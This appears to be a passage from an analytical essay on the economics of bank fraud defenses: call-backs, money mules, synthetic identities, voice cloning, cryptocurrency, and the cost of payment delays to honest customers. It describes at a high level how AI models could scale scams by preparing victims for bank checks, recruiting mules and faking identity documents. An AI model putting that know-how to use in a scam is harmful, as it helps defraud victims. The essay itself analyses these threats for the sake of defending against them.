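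In a call-back, the bank, or an employee who has received an urgent payment request, phones a number already on file. A thief who has only a password can't answer that call. The check is weaker when a scammer has persuaded the account holder to send the money, since the victim will confirm the payment. The scammer then has to prepare the victim for the bank's questions. If that takes 30 minutes and half of the victims back out, each completed payment takes the scammer an hour, and one person can collect at most 160 payments a month.

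### What AI changes

A model that can write a ransom note can probably also negotiate the ransom. In the romance-scam experiment, volunteers complied with an AI agent's request more often than with a human operator's. Preparing a victim for the bank's call is a similar task, so a model could reduce the hour of work in the last example to almost nothing.

Recruiting mules also takes persuasion, usually with a story about a work-from-home job. If recruiting one takes five hours, a full-time recruiter finds 32 a month, and at $8,100 each, those mules bring in about $259,000. The recruiter's wages are small by comparison, so only the recruiter's hours limit the thefts. If a model did 90% of the work, the same person could recruit 320 a month, as long as that many people fell for the story. Each mule would still need a bank account and be useful only once or twice.

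**Synthetic identities.** A thief can avoid mules by opening accounts in the names of invented people. Florêncio and Herley thought this would take too much work at scale, because US banks required government identification and a visit to a branch, usually in front of a camera. If each account survived five transfers, a thief would need one account for every five stolen passwords. AI can help fake the documents and faces that banks check when they open accounts online. The $15 image that fooled a cryptocurrency exchange shows that passing a weak remote check may cost an attacker little, but a branch visit still takes a person's time.

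Voice cloning can make a fraudulent phone call sound like the victim's manager or daughter, so a familiar voice is now weak evidence of who is calling. Cloning alone doesn't defeat a call-back to the number on file, because the attacker would also have to control the phone that rings. Attackers can try to change that number beforehand, so a bank has to protect number changes at least as carefully as payments.

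Florêncio and Herley's argument depends on banks that can reverse a transfer. Nobody can normally reverse a confirmed cryptocurrency payment, so a thief who takes coins directly, or an extortionist paid in them, doesn't need a mule to make the payment final. But a victim who owns no cryptocurrency still has to buy it, often with a bank transfer that the bank can delay, and a criminal who wants ordinary money still has to find someone to exchange the coins.

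### Harms that skip the bank

A saboteur who wants to wipe a hospital's records doesn't have to sell anything or persuade anyone, so payment checks wouldn't help. Redirecting the saboteur to an isolated copy could help, because they would wipe the copy instead of the real records. Fake passwords would help only if they raised the alarm in time, because the saboteur can destroy records without anyone sorting the results first.

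Spies don't need to cash out either, but they have to find what matters in the material they steal. False documents could waste an analyst's time or lead a government to a wrong conclusion. However, GTG-20006 already used agents to sort what it stole, and an intelligence service that wants one ministry's mail will probably pay people to check the rest. People who steal access to AI models can also use it immediately, without selling it.

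### What delays cost honest customers

Almost every payment that a bank delays is legitimate. Suppose customers make a million payments to new payees, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the bank calls the customer about all million. At five minutes per call, customers spend about 83,000 hours on the phone, or 833 hours for each fraudulent payment. If the bank instead calls about only the most suspicious 1%, and these include half of the frauds, customers spend 833 hours in total, or about 17 for each fraud that gets a call. The other 50 frauds go through unchecked.

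These defenses can cause some customers more harm than a five-minute delay. A one-day hold can make someone miss a rent payment or lose a house purchase, and a rule against large deposits into new accounts affects people who have just arrived in a country more than those who have banked there for years. A card issuer that refuses payments to a suspect bank also cuts off that bank's honest merchants. A bank can reduce these problems by letting customers approve a payee before they need to send money urgently, but a scammer who has several weeks to manipulate a victim can ask them to do that too.
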